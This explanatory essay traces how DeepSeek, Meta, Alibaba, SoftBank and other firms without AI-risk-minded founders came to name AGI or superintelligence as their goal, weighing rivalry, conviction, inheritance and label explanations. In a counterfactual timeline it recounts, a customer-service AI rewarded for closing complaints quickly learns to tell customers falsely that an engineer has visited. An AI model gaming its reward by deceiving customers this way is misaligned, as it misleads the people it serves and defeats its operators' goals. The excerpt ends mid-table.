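# Firms that took up AGI and superintelligence as goals without founders worried about AI risk

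## The question and the firms that bear on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. In the early 2010s, very few organisations named either as their goal. By late 2025, those that did included Meta, the Chinese retail and cloud company Alibaba, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund.

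DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took up AGI as a goal earlier, and all three owe their start partly to people who feared the technology they were setting out to build. Those people belonged to the AI safety community or had read its work. That community, as defined here, is the researchers, writers and funders who have argued since about 2000 that advanced AI could escape human control, and who work to prevent it. The companies that came later had no founders with such worries.

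### What the words mean

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with a former boss, Ben Goertzel, according to TIME's profile of Legg. The profile defines AGI as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the grades of AGI that Legg has since defined. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Two companies can therefore both promise AGI but mean machines that would arrive years apart.

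Most writers take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book of that name reserves the term for AI that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*. OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) use it more loosely in *Governance of superintelligence*, for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". None of these definitions comes with an agreed test, so a company can easily adopt either term, whatever it is building.

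### Three laboratories with AI-risk founders

An AI-risk founder is someone who founded or first funded a firm partly because of the AI safety community's arguments. This description fits some of the three laboratories better than others.

The neuroscientist Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, that all three were connected to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and an early voice of the AI safety community. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major backer when he and his venture firm invested £1.4 million. About two years later, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and said that superintelligent machines might follow humanity to Mars and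 destroy it there. Musk had not considered this, and he soon invested too.

The goal itself had other sources. Legg told TIME that the forecast he still holds, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, came from reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil more than twenty years earlier, when Legg was a software engineer. Yudkowsky certainly gave the founders their route to funding. The founders also believed they were the right people to go first because they understood the risks. Thiel's motive is less clear.

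OpenAI's origins are better documented. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, published two blog posts. In *Machine Intelligence*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", recommended Bostrom's book, and asked governments to regulate. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed Yudkowsky's research institute. On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory whose mission would be to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied "Agree on all". OpenAI launched that December. The emails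 became public through the later lawsuit between the two men and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Musk gives a more dramatic account of OpenAI's origin. Testifying in April 2026, he traced it to Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist" in an argument over whether machines might replace people (Fortune, 2026). Metz and colleagues place that argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Musk had already agreed to Altman's outline by then, so the insult may have strengthened his resolve, but it cannot have started the project.

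Fear of AI and ordinary competitiveness were hard to tell apart at OpenAI from the start. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his colleagues that they must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo similarly says in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* (2025) that the founders did not trust Hassabis with the power AGI would bring.

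In a February 2023 tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The claim about DeepMind agrees with the Times's reporting. The claim about OpenAI deserves more caution, because Altman was needling a man who had been attacking his company, and in 2015 he had singled out Bostrom, not Yudkowsky, for praise.

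Anthropic has the clearest tie. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models and had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see AI as one of the gravest dangers. According to Metz and colleagues, he thought OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 was making the laboratory too commercial. He and other researchers tried and failed to persuade the board to push Altman out, then left. Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice-president for safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

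Anthropic's first investors came from the same circle. The company named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor in its $124 million first round. Tallinn co-founded Skype, had long funded AI-risk research and had earlier invested in DeepMind. The other investors included the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who has funded much of effective altruism's work on AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the next round, and Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors.

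### The question, and why people argue about it

Did firms without founders worried about AI risk take up AGI and superintelligence as goals through competition, with little contact with the AI safety community, or did that community's ideas reach them too, but less directly?

People care about this question because some critics blame AI-risk writers for the race they warned about. If rivalry alone can lead a company to adopt the goal, those writers did less to start the race than the critics say, though rivalry with OpenAI still depends on OpenAI having been founded. The answer also matters to anyone deciding whether to publish another warning or start another laboratory in the name of safety.

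Companies were competing over AI before OpenAI existed. In 2012 the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students built a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy, and then auctioned themselves. Metz and colleagues describe Microsoft, Google and the Chinese search company Baidu bidding up the price until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. DeepMind had dropped out early. Large companies were thus willing to bid for AI researchers without any fear of superintelligence. But they wanted people who could make image recognition and similar products work, and only DeepMind, of the four bidders, had AGI as its stated purpose. The question is how that purpose spread to companies that were already spending heavily on AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

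### Which firms count

A late adopter is a firm that publicly took up AGI or superintelligence as a goal after OpenAI had done so, and that had no founder worried about AI risk. Classifying a firm depends on where its founders came from, when it first stated the goal publicly, and what contact its leaders had already had with the AI safety community. Contact does not disqualify a firm, but it changes what the case can show. Direct exposure means the leaders had read the community's work, met its members, funded it or hired from it before they adopted the goal. Second-hand exposure means the ideas reached them only through other laboratories' products, staff, slogans or press coverage.

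| Firm | Founder, or leader at adoption | Public statement of the goal | Known earlier contact | Late adopter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, hedge-fund manager | AGI, April 2023 | None known | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder | AGI, January 2024; superintelligence, 2025 | Direct: talks with DeepMind, dinner with Musk | Yes |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, chief executive | AGI, February 2025; superintelligence, September 2025 | None known | Yes |
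| Zhipu | Researchers from Tsinghua University | AGI, by 2024 | None known | Yes |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, AI researcher | AGI, by 2024 | None known | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, formerly of the AI company SenseTime | AGI, by 2024 | None known | Yes |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive | AGI, 2019, jointly with OpenAI; superintelligence, 2025 | Direct: OpenAI from 2016 | Borderline |
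| Amazon | Andy Jassy, chief executive | AGI, 2023, as the name of a team | Direct but slight: a 2018 conference debate | Yes, if a team's name counts as a goal |
| SoftBank | Masayoshi Son, founder | Superintelligence, June 2024 | None known beyond business dealings with Altman | Yes |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look in a table. "By 2024" gives the latest possible date, and Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax may well have stated the goal earlier. "None known" is weak evidence of no contact, because people read books and blogs without telling anyone. Nobody founded Microsoft in 1975 or Amazon in 1994 out of worry about superintelligence, so for older companies like these, the views of whoever was in charge when the company adopted the goal matter more than the founders' original motives.

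A firm can also hold the goal privately before announcing it. In a June 2015 email, Altman called for "the first general AI", but the opening paragraph he drafted for OpenAI's launch announcement that December promised only to advance "digital intelligence". Firms that seem to have adopted the goal late may also have kept it private at first. A single announcement proves little about commitment, so it helps to know whether the goal lasted. It did at DeepSeek, where Liang was still pressing AGI on investors in May 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

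Two companies have the right dates but don't qualify because of their founders. Musk launched xAI in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, and it would be a model case if rivalry were the only criterion. But Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, and in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks. Counting xAI would mean using a donor to the AI safety community as evidence that the race did not need that community.

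Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, doesn't qualify either, because he was worried about AI risk, as the firm's name suggests. In January 2016, he had already written to his OpenAI co-founders that if AI advanced suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

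Microsoft is harder to place. It technically meets the definition, since Bill Gates and Paul Allen were not AI-risk founders, but it took up the goal of AGI through its contracts with OpenAI. It offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million in 2016, invested $1 billion in 2019, and first spoke of building AGI as OpenAI's partner. When it set up its own superintelligence team in 2025, it put Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, in charge. Because Microsoft had so much contact with AI-risk thinking, it is poor evidence about firms that had little, though it can show how a goal passes from one company to another.

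### Hearing an idea, accepting it, acting on it

Hearing a warning doesn't mean being persuaded by it, though arguments about influence often treat contact as persuasion. Musk is the case where every step from hearing the warning to acting on it is visible. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, reports that he fell silent for almost a minute after Hassabis raised the danger of AI, decided that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million.

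Zuckerberg heard the same warning from Musk and rejected it. On 19 November 2014 he had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with four Facebook colleagues, including Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI laboratory. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that the Facebook side spent the meal trying to talk Musk out of his fears and failed. Zuckerberg called such fears "hysterical" in 2016 and Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. In January 2016 LeCun organised a symposium on the future of AI in New York. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended and noted the optimism in the room in *The Future of AI* (Tegmark, 2016). A year later LeCun went to the institute's private meeting at Asilomar in California. Outside Microsoft, nobody in the table had more direct exposure to the warning than Meta's leaders, who rejected it for years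 before they adopted the goal.

That sequence is less odd than it sounds, because the warning combines two claims, that machines may come to surpass people and that such machines could escape control. In his quarrel with Musk, Page accepted the first claim and welcomed the prospect. A company could likewise take from the AI safety community an idea of what might be possible while discarding the community's reason for raising it. The dinner does not show whether Meta did so.

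Hosting a discussion of AI risk is even weaker evidence. At a conference that Amazon and Jeff Bezos organised in Palm Springs in March 2018, the author Sam Harris warned that an arms race might leave too little time to build superintelligence safely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered, "This is something you have made up," and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, came up from the audience to support Brooks. Metz does not record what Bezos thought of the exchange.

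People who accept the danger can also respond to it in different ways. In 2015 Altman asked governments to regulate superhuman AI, then within about three months proposed that he and Musk build it. He gave the danger as a reason both times. DeepMind's founders were worried too, so when Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI it produced. Google agreed and paid $650 million. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

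## Four explanations and who holds them

In January 2024, about ten years after losing DeepMind to Google, Zuckerberg adopted DeepMind's goal of building AGI. People give four explanations for why companies do this. The rivalry explanation is that a company adopts the goal because OpenAI's success threatens its business, staff or standing. The conviction explanation is that its leaders come to the goal through curiosity, science or research results, whatever their rivals do. The inheritance explanation is that the goal came from AI-risk thinking and reached the late adopters through the laboratories they copied. The label explanation is that the company adopts only the words, to please staff, investors or the public, and keeps building what it would have built anyway.

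Most of the people who hold these views were arguing about whether the AI safety community had started the race, and few had Alibaba or SoftBank in mind. They often wrote in comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites used by that community, and many were judging their own community's record. Their arguments are informal and mostly concern DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so applying them to the later companies takes some care.

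### Rivalry

The argument from rivalry starts with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that it grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI. Companies in advertising, cloud computing or online shopping could now see both a new market and a threat to their old one. They usually had the money and computers to respond, but researchers were harder to find. Few people knew how to train the largest models, and many of them wanted to work on AGI. A company that offered them only work on customer-service bots would lose them to one with a more ambitious goal, so companies named AGI as their goal. They could do this even if nobody there had read about AI risk or believed that AGI was close.

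Without the premise about hiring, rivalry explains why a company would build a chatbot but not why it would announce AGI as a goal. Google, Microsoft and Baidu competed for Hinton in 2012 without announcing any such goal.

A more general version of the argument doesn't depend on ChatGPT. William Kiely set it out in 2026 in *williamkiely's shortform*, a running thread of short posts on LessWrong, after reading Sebastian Mallaby's new biography of Hassabis. The thread quotes Mallaby on a private meeting of philosophers and technologists that DeepMind arranged in 2015. Hassabis let Musk host it at Musk's headquarters in Hawthorne, California, partly to keep potential rivals close. Musk listened to the founders' presentations, then started OpenAI with Altman to compete with them. One reader remarked that it was as if the AI safety community had created OpenAI. Another objected to the "as if",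 saying that Bostrom's book and a conference in Puerto Rico had led Musk directly to OpenAI.

Kiely at first disagreed with the remark but later came to think it "true enough". Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute, and the institute's Max Tegmark welcomed OpenAI's creation in a 2017 book, so at least part of the community approved at the time.

But Kiely also argued that the community's help had not been necessary, and that a race to AGI among several companies "just seems like the default path in retrospect". Kiely reasoned that AI was going to matter a great deal eventually, whether or not people saw it coming, and that in a market economy several firms would probably have ended up competing to build increasingly powerful AI. Since people like to think well of themselves, the challengers would have announced good motives, such as keeping one company from getting all the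 power. Someone might have had to pitch the project to Musk or another billionaire in different terms, and it might have started in a different year.

Most paths look like the default in hindsight. Kiely's premise about markets explains why firms would compete, as they already did in 2012, but not why any would aim at AGI. Kiely also imagines competitors to DeepMind, which met its first major backer through Yudkowsky, so this default path begins after the AI safety community had already made a difference. The premise about good motives is more useful for judging the late adopters. If any challenger would have claimed to act for humanity's benefit, a company that claims this today need not have got the idea from AI-risk thinking. Three people voted on Kiely's comment, and its agreement score was −5. Kiely asked for their reasons but had heard none.

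A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view. They argue that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety community, and that companies would have had reason to do safety work anyway because customers don't want a black box.

Ngo objects more sharply to the idea that someone else would have done it. Researchers who worried about speeding up AI often reassured themselves with that thought, and Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team did so before the launch. But the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also said they were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and who gave the same excuse. If so, much of the competition before ChatGPT was among people with AI-risk ideas, and rivalry between ordinary companies explains only what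 came afterwards. That rivalry may still be enough to explain the late adopters, since DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Amazon and SoftBank all announced the goal after November 2022.

### Conviction

Some engineers might have tried to build thinking machines even without rivals to catch up with or warnings about AI risk to inspire them. The fullest statement of this view is the lead comment under David Manheim's *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an alternative history posted on LessWrong. The commenter imagines a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone who directly replaced them, and guesses that by 2025 it would look much like ours. Different people and organisations would be in the lead, progress would be perhaps six months to a year behind, and fewer people would worry about doom or work on alignment.

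The commenter reasons that the idea of AGI was already everywhere. Introductory philosophy courses discussed thinking machines, and many people knew of the Turing test. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. Science fiction was full of robot takeovers, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were estimating when computers would overtake people. Technically minded people were the most likely to absorb these ideas, and as neural networks improved, they would still have tried to beat humans at Go or build much better chatbots. The commenter accepts that Yudkowsky connected founders with funders, but compares him to a catalyst. Many people were pursuing similar opportunities, so others would have made similar connections a bit later or less well.

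Legg's story fits this account well, since he took his forecast of human-level AI from Kurzweil years before DeepMind existed. But according to the Mallaby passage in Kiely's thread, Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety and approached Thiel at a Singularity Summit, a gathering where futurists discussed machines that outsmart people. Legg could have formed the ambition alone, but he met a co-founder through the AI safety community and neighbouring groups.

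Manheim agreed that AI rebellion was a stock theme of science fiction, but replied that it would have remained one without decades of serious discussion, much like uploading human minds or terraforming Mars. Mars is an awkward example, because Musk founded SpaceX to settle people there, and one rich enthusiast was enough to turn the idea into a company. But nearly everyone else who had read the same novels did not try to settle Mars, which is roughly Manheim's point.

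Most people who had heard of AGI did not believe in it, let alone act on it. *The AI people have been right a lot* includes one person's admission that they had thought AI was a "nothingburger" and a forecast of AGI by 2047 was absurdly optimistic. Few specialists believed in it either. In 2019 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave colleagues a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away because existing methods would keep improving with scale. Ngo recalls that almost nobody else at DeepMind, apart from Legg, had much sympathy for this view. If few people shared Leike's confidence even at a laboratory founded to build AGI, the general culture is unlikely to have instilled it in many company leaders.

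However, the belief also had sources outside the AI safety community. Around 2018 Dario Amodei wrote an internal document at OpenAI arguing that a "big blob of compute" would go a long way towards AGI. Ngo considers an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, to be among the published essays closest to it. Sutton drew the lesson from the history of AI research, so someone could have reached the same view by studying what had worked.

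Results can persuade people who are unmoved by arguments. In another LessWrong thread, a commenter says that famous AI scientists had known the arguments about risk for years but took them seriously only when machines impressed them. On this view, OpenAI contributed by showing them what its GPT language models could do. Executives could have adopted AGI as a goal in the same way. If a chief executive tried ChatGPT and concluded that AGI was possible, the conviction would be sincere, but it would have come from the work of a laboratory started by founders worried about AI risk. The clearest cases of independent conviction would be leaders who held the goal before ChatGPT, or who adopted it because of their own laboratory's results.

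### Inheritance

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the people who feared superintelligent AI inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. He adds that they are now persuading Western governments of the same thing. They also had influence through effective altruism, a movement that supplied several of Anthropic's early backers. Alton notes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky was a key inspiration for the movement and its founders.

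In a detailed timeline, Manheim tries to work out what would have happened without all this. In that timeline, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell never start to worry, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside far-future science fiction. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Neural networks still make their breakthrough in image recognition, but companies take years longer to buy the chips and refit the data centres. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for traffic routing and advertising auctions, and nobody stages televised Go matches. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, still comes out of work on machine translation, and it spreads because it runs easily on many chips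 at once. Nobody calls any of this "general" or has yet tried making the models larger and larger.

In 2021 cloud providers quietly begin to offer language models, as they would a new kind of storage. The models fall between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the industry calls them "Language Parroting Systems". Vendors see little reason to pay people to rate the answers and then train on the ratings, so the models stay blunt. By 2023 businesses are using them for customer support and sales pitches, while hobbyists experiment with smaller models given away by researchers at the big firms. The hobbyists are the first to train much larger models, using stolen data, and they get significantly better results. They can't afford to go further, and over the next couple of years the big firms take the idea without saying so.

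Progress then speeds up. In 2025 the largest models are trained with as much computing as GPT-3.5, the model behind OpenAI's first ChatGPT. Accidents follow. In one, a telecom company rewards its customer-service program for closing complaints quickly, and the program learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, vendors sell more monitoring dashboards, and nobody calls for a pause. By 2026 companies are training models as large as GPT-4 for a few million dollars, instead of a hundred million or more, because hardware has improved. In 2027 they spend billions, and their internal models leap ahead while outsiders believe that progress has stalled. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in our own world, and people start to treat safety as urgent, but it is probably too late.

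Manheim acknowledges at the end that his story isn't evidence. He offers it to people who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruists for speeding up AI. He agrees that they did, but argues that without them AI's rise would have been later and steeper, with much less attention to safety and no extra time to solve problems that nobody had raised.

Manheim and his lead commenter disagree less about the technology than they appear to. In Manheim's timeline, the computing power behind GPT-3.5 arrives about three years late, while the commenter expects a delay of a year at most. Both expect large companies to reach that point. They differ over whether anybody would have called the result AGI, and Manheim's timeline can't settle that because he assumes from the start that nobody takes AGI seriously. The commenter removes only Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their direct replacements, leaving Kurzweil and the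 philosophy courses in place.

The steep rise depends on what AI researchers call an overhang, in which hardware keeps improving but nobody uses it fully, so progress comes quickly once somebody does. Ngo distrusts overhang arguments, having watched colleagues use them to defend their own work on more capable systems. Each colleague assumed that some other bottleneck would hold progress back later, and together they found reasons to speed up almost everything. Ngo points out that, on the simplest view of progress, earlier work lets people do more later. Hardware also depends on AI, since the boom has redirected huge sums towards it. AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. A world without the boom might therefore have had worse chips in 2027. Manheim partly anticipates this by having cryptocurrency and other uses pay for better hardware,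 and by having the Dutch firm ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines break up during the pandemic. A good part of the fast ending depends on that breakup, which is only loosely connected to whether anyone worried about AI.

Manheim made his best challenge in the comments, where he asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models if they had led the field "with the goals and incentives they had". He was objecting to the assumption that technology arrives on a fixed schedule, and noted that solar and nuclear power had both languished for a couple of decades for lack of excitement and market pressure. His question concerns the weak point of the rivalry explanation, because companies can only compete for a market after someone has shown that it exists.

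One reader suggested that Replika, an app that offers users an artificial companion, might have shown that larger models work better if OpenAI hadn't. Its customers would have wanted companions that could write an essay or check a child's homework, and the company would have had to build larger models to provide them. Manheim answered that Replika's original type of network scaled badly and that the company soon replaced it with a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2, so the supposed alternative to OpenAI depended on OpenAI's work. But Manheim's own story weakens the point of his question a little. Hobbyists with almost no money discover that larger models work better, and the big firms copy them within a couple of years, so the firms' original goals delay the technology but don't prevent it.

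Ngo's case for inheritance is more concrete because it concerns things people built. OpenAI went from GPT-1, which was mainly Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever's project, to the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3 because Amodei pushed for it. He justified this largely as a way to help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. For GPT-3, he led an effort to scale training to 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Before leaving OpenAI, he also released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with size, data and computing. Ngo thinks the paper did much to convince academics that AGI was plausible.

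Safety-minded researchers also helped develop the methods that turned text predictors into usable assistants. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Leike and Amodei developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. John Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers joined the project for that reason. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

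Christiano disputes how much this mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo answers with OpenAI's own test of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained on human feedback. Raters preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only by imitation. This is good evidence that training on human feedback made models more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence about whether another company would have found the method. Ngo also describes dissent within OpenAI, where he understands that Christiano opposed Amodei's push for larger models.

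*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo's series on LessWrong, stresses how many people the AI safety community never won over. LeCun remained unconvinced in 2024, and the community had little influence on Chinese projects. The reply also treats Musk as someone who never fully understood the danger, since he co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. The three laboratories with AI-risk founders didn't have a secure lead either. On an index that combines many tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A company could evidently come close to the front without sharing those founders' fears. But Meta had ChatGPT to imitate by then, so we can't infer from its result how far it would have got without OpenAI's example.

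Another dispute in 2026 was over how much the AI safety community had contributed to AI capabilities, including by helping to create the AGI laboratories. One participant in a LessWrong thread conceded that the community had done a somewhat small share of all work on AI capabilities. But the participant argued that most other researchers didn't take AGI seriously, and that safety-minded people had done a considerably larger share of the work by those who did, and had helped create the laboratories. Now that the idea of AGI was widespread, the participant expected new recruits to AI safety to speed up AI progress much less. The reply was that helping to create the laboratories should count as work on capabilities, which would make the community responsible for a very significant share of the past decade's total.

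Nobody in the exchange estimated either share, and any estimate depends on how much credit a founder or funder deserves for what employees later invent. The reply also distinguished people who work out for themselves where AI is heading, and guide everyone else, from the many researchers who now talk about AGI mainly because it has become respectable. That distinction fits the late adopters better than it fits OpenAI. By that account, a company could adopt the goal from others without knowing where it came from.

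People also disagree about how much of this history depended on a few individuals. One LessWrong commenter guesses that without Yudkowsky the field of AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different", because Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman were already discussing the same ideas and Christiano would probably have come across them. Another doubts that effective altruists would have taken up AI so readily without him, since LessWrong was one of the three communities their movement grew from. A reader of Manheim's post adds that it's hard to know how many people would have discovered AI risk independently, because anyone capable of it had probably already absorbed Yudkowsky's version.

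People can accept the inheritance explanation without blaming those who gave the warnings. In a thread on efforts to recruit people to work on catastrophic risks, one writer suggested that if those efforts deserved the credit for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, they had probably done more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who assigns credit that generously must also count the benefits, including a group of people with a long public record of concern whom the world can now ask for advice.

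### Label

The label explanation needs the fewest assumptions. Recruits, shareholders and journalists may reward a company for announcing a goal that nobody can hold it to, even if it keeps selling the same cloud services. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the industry has presented AGI as the next big step for language models "with little proof, beyond speculation" of how large a leap that would be. A sceptic could reply that a company that recruits people by promising AGI will employ people who want to build it. They may hold their managers to the promise, and the label could then become a real goal.

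### Where the four part

The explanations make different predictions about when a company adopts the goal, what its leaders want, how the idea reaches them, what they give up for it, and whether they also adopt the warnings about AI escaping control.

| | Rivalry | Conviction | Inheritance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a competitor's success or the loss of staff | Before ChatGPT, or after a result in the company's own research | After contact with an earlier laboratory, its staff or its products | When investors, recruits or the press begin to reward the word |
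| Motive | Fear of losing customers, researchers or standing | Curiosity, or a belief that AGI is possible and worth building | A belief taken over from the earlier laboratories, perhaps with their reasons | Publicity, recruitment or a higher share price |
| Channel | The market: competitors' products, prices and job offers | General culture, scientific study or the company's own experiments | Reading, meetings and hires, or other laboratories' papers, products and slogans | Announcements by competitors, copied for their wording |
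| Cost | Heavy spending while competitors keep it up, less if they stop | Spending that continues without a product or a competitor to justify it | No firm prediction | Little change in budgets, staff or research |
| Warnings | Only where customers, regulators or recruits expect them | Whatever the leaders happen to believe about risk | Likely to come along, though the company may drop them | Perhaps some safety language, with little work behind it |

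Timing separates conviction from the other explanations fairly well if a leader's early statements survive, but it is much worse at separating rivalry from inheritance. ChatGPT was a competitor's product and also, if Ngo is right, the outcome of years of work by safety-minded researchers. A company that announced AGI as a goal in 2023 could have been responding to the threat, borrowing the ambition, or both. The channel through which the idea reached the company is more helpful here. If its leaders repeat Bostrom's definition of superintelligence or OpenAI's account of its mission, they have picked up more than news of a popular chatbot, although they may have copied the phrases without the beliefs.

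Motives are harder to use because the evidence comes mostly from the leaders themselves, and, as Kiely's argument implies, nearly every founder will report a good one. Private messages and remarks to investors deserve more weight than a launch speech. A leader who admits to an unflattering motive, such as fear of falling behind, is probably telling the truth about it.

A company's spending can show whether its stated goal is only a label, since a company that only wants the word has no reason to reorganise its research or turn down profitable work. But while competitors are spending too, rivalry explains heavy spending as well as conviction does. Conviction is the more likely explanation when a company funds research that no customer has asked for, or keeps spending after its competitors have cut back.

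A company that publicly warns about losing control of its machines, in terms close to Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's, has very probably drawn on their ideas indirectly. Silence is weaker evidence that a company was not influenced by them, because it may have heard the warning and dropped it. People also disagree about what would have happened without the AI safety community. One LessWrong writer argues that the heads of leading AI companies would never have said that their product might kill everyone, and that staff at Nvidia, Google and Meta would have been reassuring the public instead. The commenter who thinks that results persuaded the famous scientists expects that these scientists would have raised the alarm at the same level of capability anyway, and that the public could have sided with them against the companies.

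## How DeepSeek came to state AGI as its goal

DeepSeek has a better claim than most firms to have wanted AGI before ChatGPT made the goal popular. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, started building a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. If Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, bought those chips to build AGI, he cannot have been reacting to ChatGPT. But almost everything known about his reasons comes from his own account, which he gave only after ChatGPT had succeeded.

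Liang seldom speaks in public. According to a January 2025 news report, Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, he had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. The first, Yu's (2023) *The Madness of High-Flyer*, appeared in May 2023, a month after High-Flyer announced its AGI project. The same journalist interviewed him again in July 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates that interview. The other main source is the transcript of a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026, which leaked that July.

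### Buying the chips

Liang was working on AI before OpenAI existed. According to Fortune (2025), he finished a master's degree in information and communication engineering at Zhejiang University in 2010, with a thesis on tracking objects with a cheap camera. Yu writes that by 2008 he was already convinced AI would change the world. After graduating, he rented a cheap place in Chengdu and tried to break into one field after another until he succeeded in finance. The thesis is the only evidence here that dates from that period, and it is ordinary computer-vision research unrelated to AGI.

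The purchases are easier to date than the motives.

| Date | What High-Flyer or DeepSeek did | What Liang has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Had about 100 graphics cards | Curiosity, more than any business plan |
| 2019 | Set up an AI company, which built the Fire-Flyer 1 cluster with 1,100 cards for about 200 million yuan | Curiosity about the limits of what AI can do |
| 2021 | Invested 1 billion yuan in Fire-Flyer 2, with about 10,000 A100s | GPT-3 had made it clear that AI needed a lot of computing |
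| Late 2022 | Began hiring for large language models | ChatGPT had just become popular |
| April 2023 | Announced a separate organisation for AGI, soon named DeepSeek | AGI was probably one of the hardest things left to do |
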